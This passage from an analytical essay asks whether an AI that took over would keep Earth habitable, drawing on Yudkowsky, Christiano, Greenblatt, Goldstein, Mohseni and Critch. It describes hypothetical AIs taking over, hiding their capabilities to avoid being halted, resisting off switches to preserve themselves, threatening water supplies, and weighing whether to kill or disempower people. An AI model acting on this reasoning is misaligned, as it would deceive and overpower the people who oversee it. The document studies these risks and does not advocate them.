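In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates how much energy an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose that fraction of its energy. Keeping people alive might take much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

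The 800 gigawatts covers the energy people get from their food, but not the energy it takes to grow it. If the AI grew the food under lamps, and 1% of the electricity ended up as energy in the food, feeding everyone would take 80 terawatts, four times as much power as people use today. That is still only about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output.

If the shell lay inside the Earth's orbit, a gap wouldn't be enough, because the Earth would receive its ordinary sunlight plus about the same amount of energy again as heat from the shell. By the energy balance that Balbi and Lingam use, this would warm the planet by more than 50 °C, which would kill everyone. To prevent this, the AI would also have to shade the Earth from the shell or send the waste heat in another direction, which is a small job compared with building the shell.

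### The cost in time

An AI that planned to spread to other stars would lose very little by giving up the Sun. It would lose more by starting late, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) puts that loss at about one part in five billion a year. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, and a five-year delay about one part in a billion.

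*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that expects AIs to keep people alive but powerless, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. By that count, a month's delay loses a fifteenth of a galaxy, which is billions of stars if the galaxy is like ours. Leaving the Sun alone forever loses one star.

Estimates of the delay are mostly guesswork. In his reply to Soares below *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by closer to a month than a year. With the much faster progress that MIRI expects, he says, the delay would be hours or days. Avoiding this delay accounts for most of the billionth to a trillionth that he thinks an AI could gain by killing people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and a loss of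 probably well under a billionth.

Neither of them shows a calculation, but a simple one suggests they are roughly right. Suppose sparing the Earth forces the AI to start with half as many factories. It then falls behind by the time its industry takes to double, whether that is a month or a year. An AI that started with a tenth of the factories and doubled them every year would fall about 3.3 years behind and lose about seven parts in ten billion of the galaxies within reach. So *c* stays below a billionth across a wide range of assumptions, provided the AI cares how much it ends up with and not how soon.

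### Keeping the Earth or only the people

The cost also depends on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt distinguishes between preserving the Earth, keeping people alive in shelters, and uploading them (scanning their brains and running the copies on computers).

| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's guess at the cost | What happens to air, water and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | Probably less than a billionth | They stay fit for people |
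| People in shelters | Less than preserving the Earth | They need to be right only inside the shelters |
| Uploaded minds | Perhaps a trillionth, or even less | Nobody needs them |

Caring more about people wouldn't necessarily make an AI choose an option that uses more resources. If it wants people to go on living, and counts life in a shelter as fully meeting that goal, it will choose shelters however much it values people, because they take fewer resources than keeping the Earth habitable. If it counts an uploaded mind as a living person, it will choose uploading for the same reason. To preserve the Earth's air and water, it would have to care about the Earth itself or about people's wish to go on living there.

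Some options would take even fewer resources. A reply in the discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an AI that doesn't even upload people, but lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. An AI that cared only about humanity's future might be satisfied with this.

The cost could also rise if the AI made its decision late. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI willing to pay a dollar for each person's survival. Air costs nothing today because the Earth supplies it. Once AIs were taking the planet apart, each person would need an artificial habitat with its own oxygen and food, which would cost more than a dollar.

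### Would a rich AI be generous?

Yudkowsky's $77 is the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion as the sunlight reaching the Earth is of the Sun's total output. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie or a Lego set, but would do so only if he wanted it. In the inequality, great wealth makes *c* small but doesn't change *v*.

Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One puts his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Someone who predicted that such a rich man would give a little to the less fortunate would have been right.

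But he gave the money to causes of his own choosing. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault gave out $77 at random, he would run out of money before making three billion gifts, and there are far more than three billion things to spend $77 on. An AI would likewise have countless uses for a billionth of its resources. Another commenter imagines an AI called GPT-100 saying that if it gave humans an Earth, every copy of GPT-99 and GPT-98 would want one too.

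The analogy of a stranger asking for $77 leaves out the possibility that an AI would have some particular interest in people. They would have built the AI, and it would have learned from their writing. Unlike the stranger, they would also be asking to keep something they already have. None of this proves that an AI would care about them.

### Why even slight concern might be hard to produce

Yudkowsky and Soares give their fullest answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the supplement to their book. They argue that concern for people can take many forms, and that very few of them would lead to a future people would want.

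Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate several ways an AI might care about people, though they expect that an AI would never get that far. It might grant every wish that stayed within an energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Or it might upload everyone into a simulation, where the first to master the system would become dictators until the stars went out.

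They also argue that an AI's preferences would distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly change them first.

These examples are more convincing about whether people would have a good future than about whether they would have air and water. People living forever under the values of the 2020s would still need to breathe, and the AI would have to make sure they could. More kinds of caring would keep living conditions intact than would give people a future they would endorse. The upload example is different, because an AI that cared in that way could let the Earth become uninhabitable.

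Soares also claims that an AI's concern would have to last as the AI became more capable and thought its goals through. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* appeared, doubts in the comments that kindness towards existing beings would survive this, because an AI might conclude that the kindest course was to create better beings instead. Another commenter replies that an AI with any kindness at all would foresee a horrifying result and avoid it.

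A self-preserving AI would protect a small concern for people for the same reason it would resist being reprogrammed: it wants to keep its goals. Habryka answered that a change in that concern needn't seem horrifying to the AI, even if it would to us. That is possible if the AI sees the change as working out what it had meant by kindness all along, because it would then not resist the change as a threat to its goals.

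### Why slight concern might be common

Christiano argues that people care a little about all sorts of things. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knows of no intelligent system that reliably doesn't care at all, and he sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

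In the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares summarises the argument as follows. Humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has seen, and they ended up caring a little about other creatures, so the chance that an AI will too starts at around 50%. Details of human evolution might reduce it to 10%, but not to 0.1%. Soares doubts that what humans feel is the right kind of concern. Another commenter, who hates factory farming and wishes chickens well, says that a future without any chickens wouldn't bother him. An AI with this attitude might avoid hurting people but see no reason to keep them around.

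AI systems also differ from other possible minds because they learn from human writing, which is full of concern for others. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI could therefore care about people roughly as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few of us would let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks an AI might pick up a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, even though it wouldn't create humans if there were none. This may be the most useful kind of concern for protecting living conditions, because it gives the AI a reason to stay away from the Earth rather than to improve it.

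Yudkowsky pictures an AI's goals as having perhaps a hundred parts, which lends some support to Christiano. If each part independently had a 1% chance of including some concern for people's living conditions, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. With a one-in-a-million chance for each part, it would be about one in 10,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether the parts would be independent.

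A goal with that many parts might include unpleasant ones too. One participant in the *Cosmopolitan values* discussion asks why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of pleasure in people's suffering, or in having power over them. Christiano agrees that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He is arguing only against the view that it wouldn't care either way. He thinks the AI would gain so few resources by killing people that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more.

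### Payment from outside

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if somebody else would pay for it. Greenblatt and Christiano both take this possibility seriously. (Trade with people themselves is a separate matter.)

In the simplest version, an AI that spreads through space might eventually meet alien civilisations, some of which might value living humans enough to buy them. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. But these records would not need an atmosphere, so selling them would give the AI no reason to preserve the Earth.

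The stranger version is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Christiano suggests that humans who survived elsewhere might run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and reward the ones that treat people well. A real AI couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation. If it put the chance at one in a million and the reward at a thousandth of what it could otherwise obtain, its expected gain from treating people well would be a billionth of that amount, about enough to make up for what it would lose by sparing the Earth.

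Soares calls one form of this reasoning "mumbojumbo", and it does require a lot to be true. Somebody has to survive, care about people on other worlds and have no better use for the resources, and the AI has to find the argument persuasive. The resources at stake are so small that even a weak case might be enough, but that also makes the conclusion sensitive to guesses that nobody can check.

### Greenblatt's estimates

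Greenblatt combines these considerations into odds for what would happen after a takeover, all of them one researcher's guesses.

He estimates an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from outside payment, and a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to save them. Together these give a 68% chance (85% × 80%) that such a motive saves them, which he rounds to 70%. He then allows for perhaps a 30% chance of much stronger concern, above a thousandth, which reduces the 20% to about 15%. He also allows that the AI might not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

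He adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Chance of many deaths, or average share killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance of many deaths | 15% |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, which adds about another 25% of humanity and brings the expected deaths to about half of all people. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean he predicts that half of humanity will die.

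His earlier guesses, in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, were higher. He put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it would kill everyone at two thirds of that. He later lowered the first figure to about 20%.

The result depends mostly on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* who shares many of Greenblatt's intuitions puts that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. This reader allows 1% for preferences from training, 1% for acausal trade with humans elsewhere, and 5% to 10% for everything to do with aliens. Replacing 85% with 15%, while keeping a 15% chance that a small motive isn't enough, lowers the chance that such a motive exists and is enough from about 72% to 13%. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,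 consider it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone than that it keeps people alive.

Greenblatt doesn't estimate how likely the Earth is to stay habitable, and we can't infer this from his other figures. People could survive in shelters after the planet became uninhabitable, and an AI could use a pandemic to take over, killing people without making the planet uninhabitable. He also counts some outcomes as death even though people's bodies might survive, such as an AI altering their minds against their will. He doesn't think disagreements of this size should change what anyone does, because losing control to an AI would be terrible even if most people lived.

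### When slight concern fails

Greenblatt gives reasons why a small motive might not be enough. AIs might be competing so fiercely that none could risk even a short delay. An AI might also never get round to acting on so small a concern. Human organisations are bad at very small, cheap priorities unrelated to their main work, because deciding what to do and arranging it can take more effort than the priority is worth to them. Greenblatt thinks an AI already planning a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to include one more item, and he considers it unlikely that an AI would fail to act for this reason.

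The remaining reason is impatience. Suppose an AI discounts the future at 5% a year, so that it values any result in a year's time at 1/1.05 of the same result now. If sparing the Earth delays everything the AI wants by a month, the loss is

1 − 1.05<sup>−1/12</sup> ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4% of everything it could obtain. That is four million times more than a billionth. The table compares other discount rates. Its first row counts only the galaxies that the AI would lose by starting late.

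| Yearly discount | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000002% | 0.00000002% |
| One in a million | 0.000008% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 17% |

A month's delay would reduce the value of the AI's future by less than a billionth only if the AI discounted the future by no more than about one part in 80 million a year. At that rate, it would value something 50 million years away at more than half of what it would be worth today. The claim that a tiny amount of concern would be enough therefore depends on the AI being extraordinarily patient.

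An impatient AI might not keep the Earth habitable even if it cared fairly strongly about people. Greenblatt's 30% chance of strong concern covers any level above a thousandth, but an AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would need a level of about four thousandths to accept a month's delay. An AI that cared less might still accept a shorter delay. If uploading everyone delayed it by only an hour, it would lose about six parts in a million, so an AI with a concern of one part in 10,000 would upload people and let the Earth become uninhabitable.

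Nobody knows how patient a future AI would be. Some training methods discount later rewards, but usually over the steps of a task rather than over years. A trained system also might not adopt the same discount as a preference.

Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over. If it discounted the future by 5% a year, a plan that took ten years to produce results would be worth 39% less to it than one that produced them immediately. Such an AI would have more reason to accept a deal that gave it something now. But impatience would hardly restrain it if a quick takeover were possible, and once in control it would be too impatient to protect the Earth.

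## People as threats, suppliers and trading partners

An AI that doesn't value people may still have a reason to keep them alive, because they run its power stations. It may also have a reason to attack them, because they can switch it off. Which reason is stronger depends on how much the AI needs people and how much they could harm it, and both change as it becomes more capable.

### From needing people to having nothing to fear

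An AI that can't run without people to supply its power and repairs would also lose a fight with them. A more capable AI might run much of its own supply chain and have some chance of winning a fight, but could still lose everything. An even more capable AI might have nothing to fear from people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, similarly sort AI systems into low, moderate and high power. They expect the difficult conflicts to involve moderate power, because such a system would be strong enough to resist its owners but weak enough to fear them.

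Need and fear don't have to fade together. An AI might be safe from attack and still depend on people to make its chips, or it might run its own factories while people could still destroy them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, therefore treats them as separate sources of leverage. In his model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them a share *x* only if

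*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Here 1 − θ is the fraction of its output the AI would lose without people's help, and γ is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output.

Suppose people need a tenth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without them, it is better off leaving them that tenth. Once machines do nearly all the work and it would lose only 5%, it no longer is. If people could also destroy 7% of its output, their leverage would be 12%, enough to keep their tenth. But if the AI's output then grew tenfold and the damage people could do stayed the same, the 7% would shrink to 0.7% and their leverage would fall to 5.7%, too little to keep it.

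These are upper limits, because an AI that bargains well will leave people only enough to keep them working, or what they could keep without a deal, if that is more. But people could become much poorer and still have clean air and water, so leverage too weak to preserve their standard of living might preserve the conditions they need to live.

Dependence may also protect only some people. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same help from several groups, they undercut one another until each group gets no more than it would have without a deal. An AI that relied on the engineers at a few chip factories would have a reason to keep the air around those factories breathable, but no such reason to look after a river on another continent.

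People could lose all leverage over an AI and still have air and water. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get everything it wanted elsewhere might leave people as they were. But people would lose out if the AI wanted what they have, as an AI with an unlimited goal would.

### Could people build a rival?

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people could endanger even an AI they had no hope of fighting themselves, because they could build another superintelligence that might rival it. He thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than protecting all its infrastructure from whatever they built next, or monitoring people who were trying to evade surveillance.

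Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard against people with much less than a trillionth of its resources, and reduce the chance that they seriously inconvenienced it to much less than one in a billion. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same discussion, suggests giving each person several superintelligent police, who could also run the person's habitat. He thinks the police would use little energy compared with keeping the person alive.

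Christiano's figure of a trillionth is generous if the AI controls the Sun's output. It would then come to 380 terawatts, or about 48 kilowatts for guarding each of eight billion people, nearly 500 times the power a human body uses. But an AI that had only just escaped its operators would not control the Sun's output, and 380 terawatts is nineteen times all the power people use today. The reply therefore works best for an AI that has already built an enormous industry, whereas a rival would be most dangerous before then.

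A weaker AI might not need to watch everyone, though. Building a leading AI system currently takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so controlling the large data centres and chip factories would stop most attempts to build a rival. This would leave people powerless but alive. Controlling these sites would work less well if people had hidden stocks of chips, or if better methods let them build a rival with very few.

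Christiano worries more about weak AIs, which might kill many people because they couldn't otherwise be sure of staying in control. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, that AI would soon be strong enough to keep people under guard with almost no effort, which weakens his argument about rivals but not his argument that an indifferent AI would want the resources people live on.

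### Why both sides would usually prefer a deal

Fighting is expensive even for the winner. The political scientist James Fearon built a model of war around this fact in 1995, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

Suppose people and an AI both want the same resources, with a total value of 1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. The AI can then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, and people can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any division that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is at least as good for both of them as fighting. As Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains, some such range exists whatever the odds, as long as war is costly. (Goldstein instead has war destroy a fraction of everything at stake. If it destroyed a fifth, the range here would be 0.56 to 0.76.)

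A deal can be better than war and still be terrible for people. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning a war, and fighting would set it back by only 0.1% of what is at stake, it would insist on at least 98.9%, leaving people with at most 1.1%. Whether they could live on that depends on what the two sides are dividing. Ordinary farming on 1.1% of the Earth's land couldn't feed eight billion people, but 1.1% of the Sun's output is billions of times more energy than they need.

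Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AIs vastly stronger than people. A person who steps on an anthill has no reason to negotiate with the ants, because the person would lose almost nothing by fighting them.

### How secrecy can prevent a deal

The two sides may disagree about who would win. In the table, the AI correctly estimates its chance of winning at 0.7, so it won't accept less than 0.6. How much people will concede depends on how likely they think the AI is to win.

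| People's estimate of the AI's chance | The most they would concede | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes, between 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | Yes, between 0.6 and 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | No |

A deal becomes impossible once people underestimate the AI's chance by more than 0.2, the combined cost of fighting.

If people underestimate the AI, it could try to correct them by showing how strong it is, but this might help them prepare or lead them to switch it off. Mohseni considers a case where people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If highly capable AIs aren't too common, and they lose less by hiding their ability than they expect to gain by continuing, they will all hide it, including the ones that share people's goals. An AI that hides its ability avoids being stopped, but people then keep underestimating it and offer it too little.

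Claiming to be strong wouldn't help the AI either, because a weak AI would have a reason to claim the same. Goldstein adds that nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, and that there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. He also expects many people to assume that AI will always be obedient, and so they may see no need to bargain.

### How a shift in strength can prevent a deal

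Even if both sides agree about the odds of winning a war, a deal can fail because those odds are about to change. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 this year and 0.9 from next year on. A war would settle the matter permanently, and each side would lose 0.1 every year from the damage.

If people fight now, they can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a year, or 6 over ten years. If they wait, the AI can insist on at least 0.8 a year from next year, which leaves them at most 0.2 a year. Even if it let them have everything this year, they would get at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 over ten years, so they do better to fight now.

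Both sides would prefer a lasting deal to war. If the AI took only 0.35 every year, people would get 0.65, which is more than the 0.6 they can expect from fighting, and the AI would do better than the 0.2 it could expect from a war this year. But by next year the AI could do better still by breaking the deal, and people know this. An AI that expects them to attack for this reason may attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a 2026 game model, likewise suggests that an AI has more incentive to fight when it expects people to strike.

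Self-preservation makes this problem worse. Goldstein points out that a bargain over an off switch is a bargain over how strong each side will be. An AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker and can expect worse terms next time, and the same is true of people who give it up. A bargain over whether the AI may improve itself also shifts the balance, because even limited improvement makes the AI stronger.

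He suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, so that people have less reason to fear waiting. Mohseni recommends binding AI systems to future terms while people can still halt their development. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans can't. That would help here only if people could check those commitments, and they can't yet read an AI's goals reliably enough to do so.

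### What trade can and can't protect

Salib and Goldstein think ordinary trade could keep people and AI at peace where a grand treaty would fail. They begin with a game in which people and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would get more if neither did.

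In this scenario, the AI then gets the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Each side can now gain 3 from every exchange of goods or services. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Because the trading has no fixed end, each side always has more to gain by continuing.

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how patient the AI must be for the argument to work. If the AI values each exchange over 0.06% less than the one before because it comes later, all its future trade is worth less than 5,000. With one exchange a day, that limit is a discount rate of about 20% a year. Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual fear. A side that expects the other to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so peace is stable only if each side trusts the other to keep trading.

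The AI must also want something that people can supply. Even an AI that was better than people at every job might gain by hiring them, because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Doing them herself would cost her $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because time spent steering repair robots would be time not spent on primes.

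This shows that the lawyer does better by hiring the accountant than by doing without her, but not that hiring her is better than seizing her office if nobody could prevent it. In the MIRI essay about the Sun, Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage assumes both parties will go on existing. European settlers could trade with Native Americans or take their land, and the land was sometimes worth more to the settlers than the trade.

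The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person. Solar panels covering that area might average 80 kilowatts, enough to run about forty of today's most powerful AI chips. If the AI could replace the cropland with panels and chips, it would gain by feeding a person only if that person's work was worth more to it than that of the forty chips.

While panels and chips are scarce, the AI may have no better use for the field. This kind of scarcity is why the economics writer Noah Smith expects people to keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything, since the limited supply of AI would go to more valuable work. But Mohseni notes that Smith makes an exception for a world where energy can readily be turned into more computing power, because starving people to run more AI might then be profitable. Salib and Goldstein, who also discuss Smith's argument, concede that an AI,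 unlike the lawyer, can copy itself and do both jobs at once.

Trade doesn't stop pollution either. An AI could pay a miner fairly for copper and still poison the river that a farmer downstream drinks from. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment do little to deter an AI that already expects its owners to switch it off. Legal rights might help, because an AI that owned property would have something to lose if the farmer sued. But the court would have to be able to collect, which again depends on whether people or the AI are stronger.

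*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) makes the strongest case that a selfish AI would spare people. Thompson argues that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI doesn't care about the future. A patient AI that controlled everyone would act like a dictator who lives off taxes, taking part of what people produced and leaving them enough to keep producing. People could also threaten to make only what they needed to survive. Since the AI can't steal what nobody has made, it might have to pay them in advance to produce more.

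A self-preserving AI that relied on people's work would have a reason to protect their living conditions, because sick and thirsty people produce less. It would install a pollution filter if doing so took less effort than the lost work was worth. This reasoning holds only if people's output is worth more to the AI than what it could produce with their land, water and energy. Unlike a dictator, who can't replace his subjects with machines, an AI that could replace people might decide to use their land for something else, even if it planned for the long term.

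### Would spoiling the air or water help an AI protect itself?

An AI that expected its operators to switch it off next week would need to stop them before then. Control over the switch, the computers and the people who decide what happens to them would protect it. Ruining the climate would take years even with very fast industrial growth, and most pollution does its harm slowly. Damage to a water supply can be quicker, but operators who were short of water could still switch the AI off.

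Environmental damage is also hard to hide. People routinely test air and water, and satellites detected the exhaust from a single group of turbines in Mississippi. An AI in a dispute with one company would, by polluting the air, make enemies of everyone who breathed it. By contrast, it might gain influence over its operators without anyone noticing, for instance by becoming too useful to switch off.

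Damaging the conditions people need to live could also hurt the AI, as long as it relied on people for electricity and repairs. If it took control away from people instead, they could still do that work.

An AI that might lose a fight therefore has good reasons to prefer disempowering people to ruining their surroundings. An AI that needed nobody would have less reason to hold back, but if it could also easily keep people under guard, poisoning them would make it very little safer. Self-protection thus gives an AI a much stronger reason to disempower people than to ruin their air or water.

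Christiano suggests that weak AI systems might threaten people to make them back down, and might carry out the threats. People need clean water much more than an AI does, so threatening the water supply could work even if the AI would rather not damage it. People might also threaten AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over, and people might need some of those resources themselves.

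War could also ruin living conditions without either side intending it. Water pumps, hospitals and data centres use the same power grid, so an attack on one could disable the others. Salib and Goldstein cite an analysis suggesting that to stop a rogue AI, people might have to shut down the internet worldwide, which would disrupt many other services.

Human armies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has its own to protect. Goldstein argues that AIs may have neither, so humans and AIs would find it harder to agree on similar limits. For example, an agreement to spare water supplies would not benefit an AI that didn't need fresh water. Humans and AIs might instead agree to spare power stations, since both need them. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory, partly so they have something comparable to lose.

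### If people fought back

One critic of Greenblatt's estimates argues that an AI takeover would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. People who saw that machines were going to make the Earth uninhabitable would resist desperately. They might defeat the AI before it became too strong, but if they failed, it would have a reason to exterminate them. The critic sees few stable situations in which an AI kills billions and then leaves the survivors alone.

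Societies also tend to withstand damage up to a point and then fail suddenly. Hospitals, power grids and factories keep most people alive in a disaster, but deaths can rise quickly if they stop working. The critic compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would ignore people after taking control and let billions die as a by-product of industry. To do so, it would have to care enough to take control without killing, but not enough to prevent billions of later deaths.

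The argument is weaker if the AI disarms people before its industry threatens them. They might then be unable to fight even if they wanted to, and an AI that could guard them with less than a trillionth of its resources would have little need to exterminate them. Many could still starve or die of heat while others survived in places the AI had no use for. Disasters can also end before they kill everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and the population later recovered.

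The argument also doesn't necessarily change how many deaths to expect. A mix of outcomes where almost everyone lives or almost everyone dies could still average the 35% death rate that Greenblatt expects if humanity survives a takeover.

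## Several AIs in competition, and selection without intent

An AI with no rivals would lose about one part in 60 billion of what it could reach by waiting a month. With a rival, it could lose far more. Suppose two AIs start with industries of the same size, each industry doubles every year, and the two end up dividing everything in proportion to their size. One spends a month making sure its factories won't ruin people's air and water, while the other starts at once. The careful AI's industry is then always 2<sup>−1/12</sup>, or about 94%, as large as its rival's. Its share of the total is

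0.944 / (1 + 0.944) ≈ 49%

instead of 50%. Before rounding, the share is 48.6%, so the careful AI gets almost 3% less than it would have had. That is more than a billion times the loss an AI without rivals would suffer from the same delay. If the industries doubled every month instead of every year, the careful AI would end up with only a third.

A late start reduces the careful AI's share by the same amount however long the competition lasts, but slower growth reduces it further every year. Suppose the careful AI filters its exhaust, stays off farmland and avoids evaporating fresh water, so its industry grows by 90% a year while its rival's grows by 100%. After ten years its industry is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%, as large as its rival's, which is about 37% of their combined industry.

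| What the careful AI does | Its share after 10 years | Its share after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a month late, then doubles every year | 49% | 49% |
| Grows 99% a year | 49% | 46% |
| Grows 90% a year | 37% | 18% |
| Grows 80% a year | 26% | 4% |

Nobody knows which row is realistic. Thirty doublings would multiply an industry a billionfold, so the last column is possible only in space, where protecting the Earth wouldn't have to slow growth much. The handicap matters most while both industries are still on the Earth, where their waste heat would endanger people long before thirty doublings.

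Christiano argues in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that moving a few days faster gains a society as a whole almost nothing, but can win one side of a conflict a much larger share. He considers this the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

One AI's restraint also wouldn't protect people for long. If the careful AI shut down its entire industry, its rival would double in size within a year and produce as much heat as the two had produced together.

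### What would remove the pressure

If both AIs wait a month, each keeps its 50% and they lose only one part in 60 billion. So two AIs that cared even slightly about people would both gain from agreeing to wait. If only one of them cared, it could compensate the other for joining in, since the other would lose almost nothing if both waited.

But each AI could gain 1.4 percentage points by secretly starting early, so the agreement needs a way to catch cheating and a penalty for it. If a cheater had an even chance of being caught, a penalty of 3% of the total would be enough to deter cheating. An AI could hide an improvement in its software much more easily than a large industry, which it could hardly hide from satellites.

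A government, or a group of AIs strong enough to overrule the rest, could also impose the same limits on everyone. Pollution laws work this way, since a company that has to install a filter doesn't fall behind if its competitors have to install one too. But the law has to cover all of them, and Mississippi's catalyst requirement left out the turbines in Southaven.

### Companies that stop needing people

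Competition could also ruin living conditions without any AI seizing power or trying to survive. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells the story of a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another.

Companies first buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it do most of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start to trade with one another, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. These companies soon need nothing from outside their network. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

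People have little reason to object at first, because the companies sell them plenty of cheap goods. The companies switch from banks to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to follow. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs, so the companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

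Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In the fastest version, each automated factory builds five more every day, so one factory could become ten million in nine days if materials lasted. The ending doesn't change, because competition rewards whichever company produces fastest. Critch therefore doubts that correcting one company's AI would be enough. He recommends giving all AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure.

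Of the three resources he names, farmland and fresh water are much likelier to run short than oxygen.

One reader, who assigns the essay to everyone they mentor in AI safety, thinks it assumes too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against companies that automate.

The companies' owners also need air and water. If their AI systems served them faithfully, the systems would warn them, and the damage would then continue only if the owners and their governments failed to agree on limits even though their own lives were at stake. Governments have avoided nuclear war for eighty years, but they have been much less successful at limiting climate change, where the harm is slow and each country gains by leaving the effort to others. The early damage from a production web would resemble climate change more than nuclear war.

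### Governments that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason governments might not step in: economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably healthy. In the past, systems that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and ran the police, a state could neglect those needs and survive.

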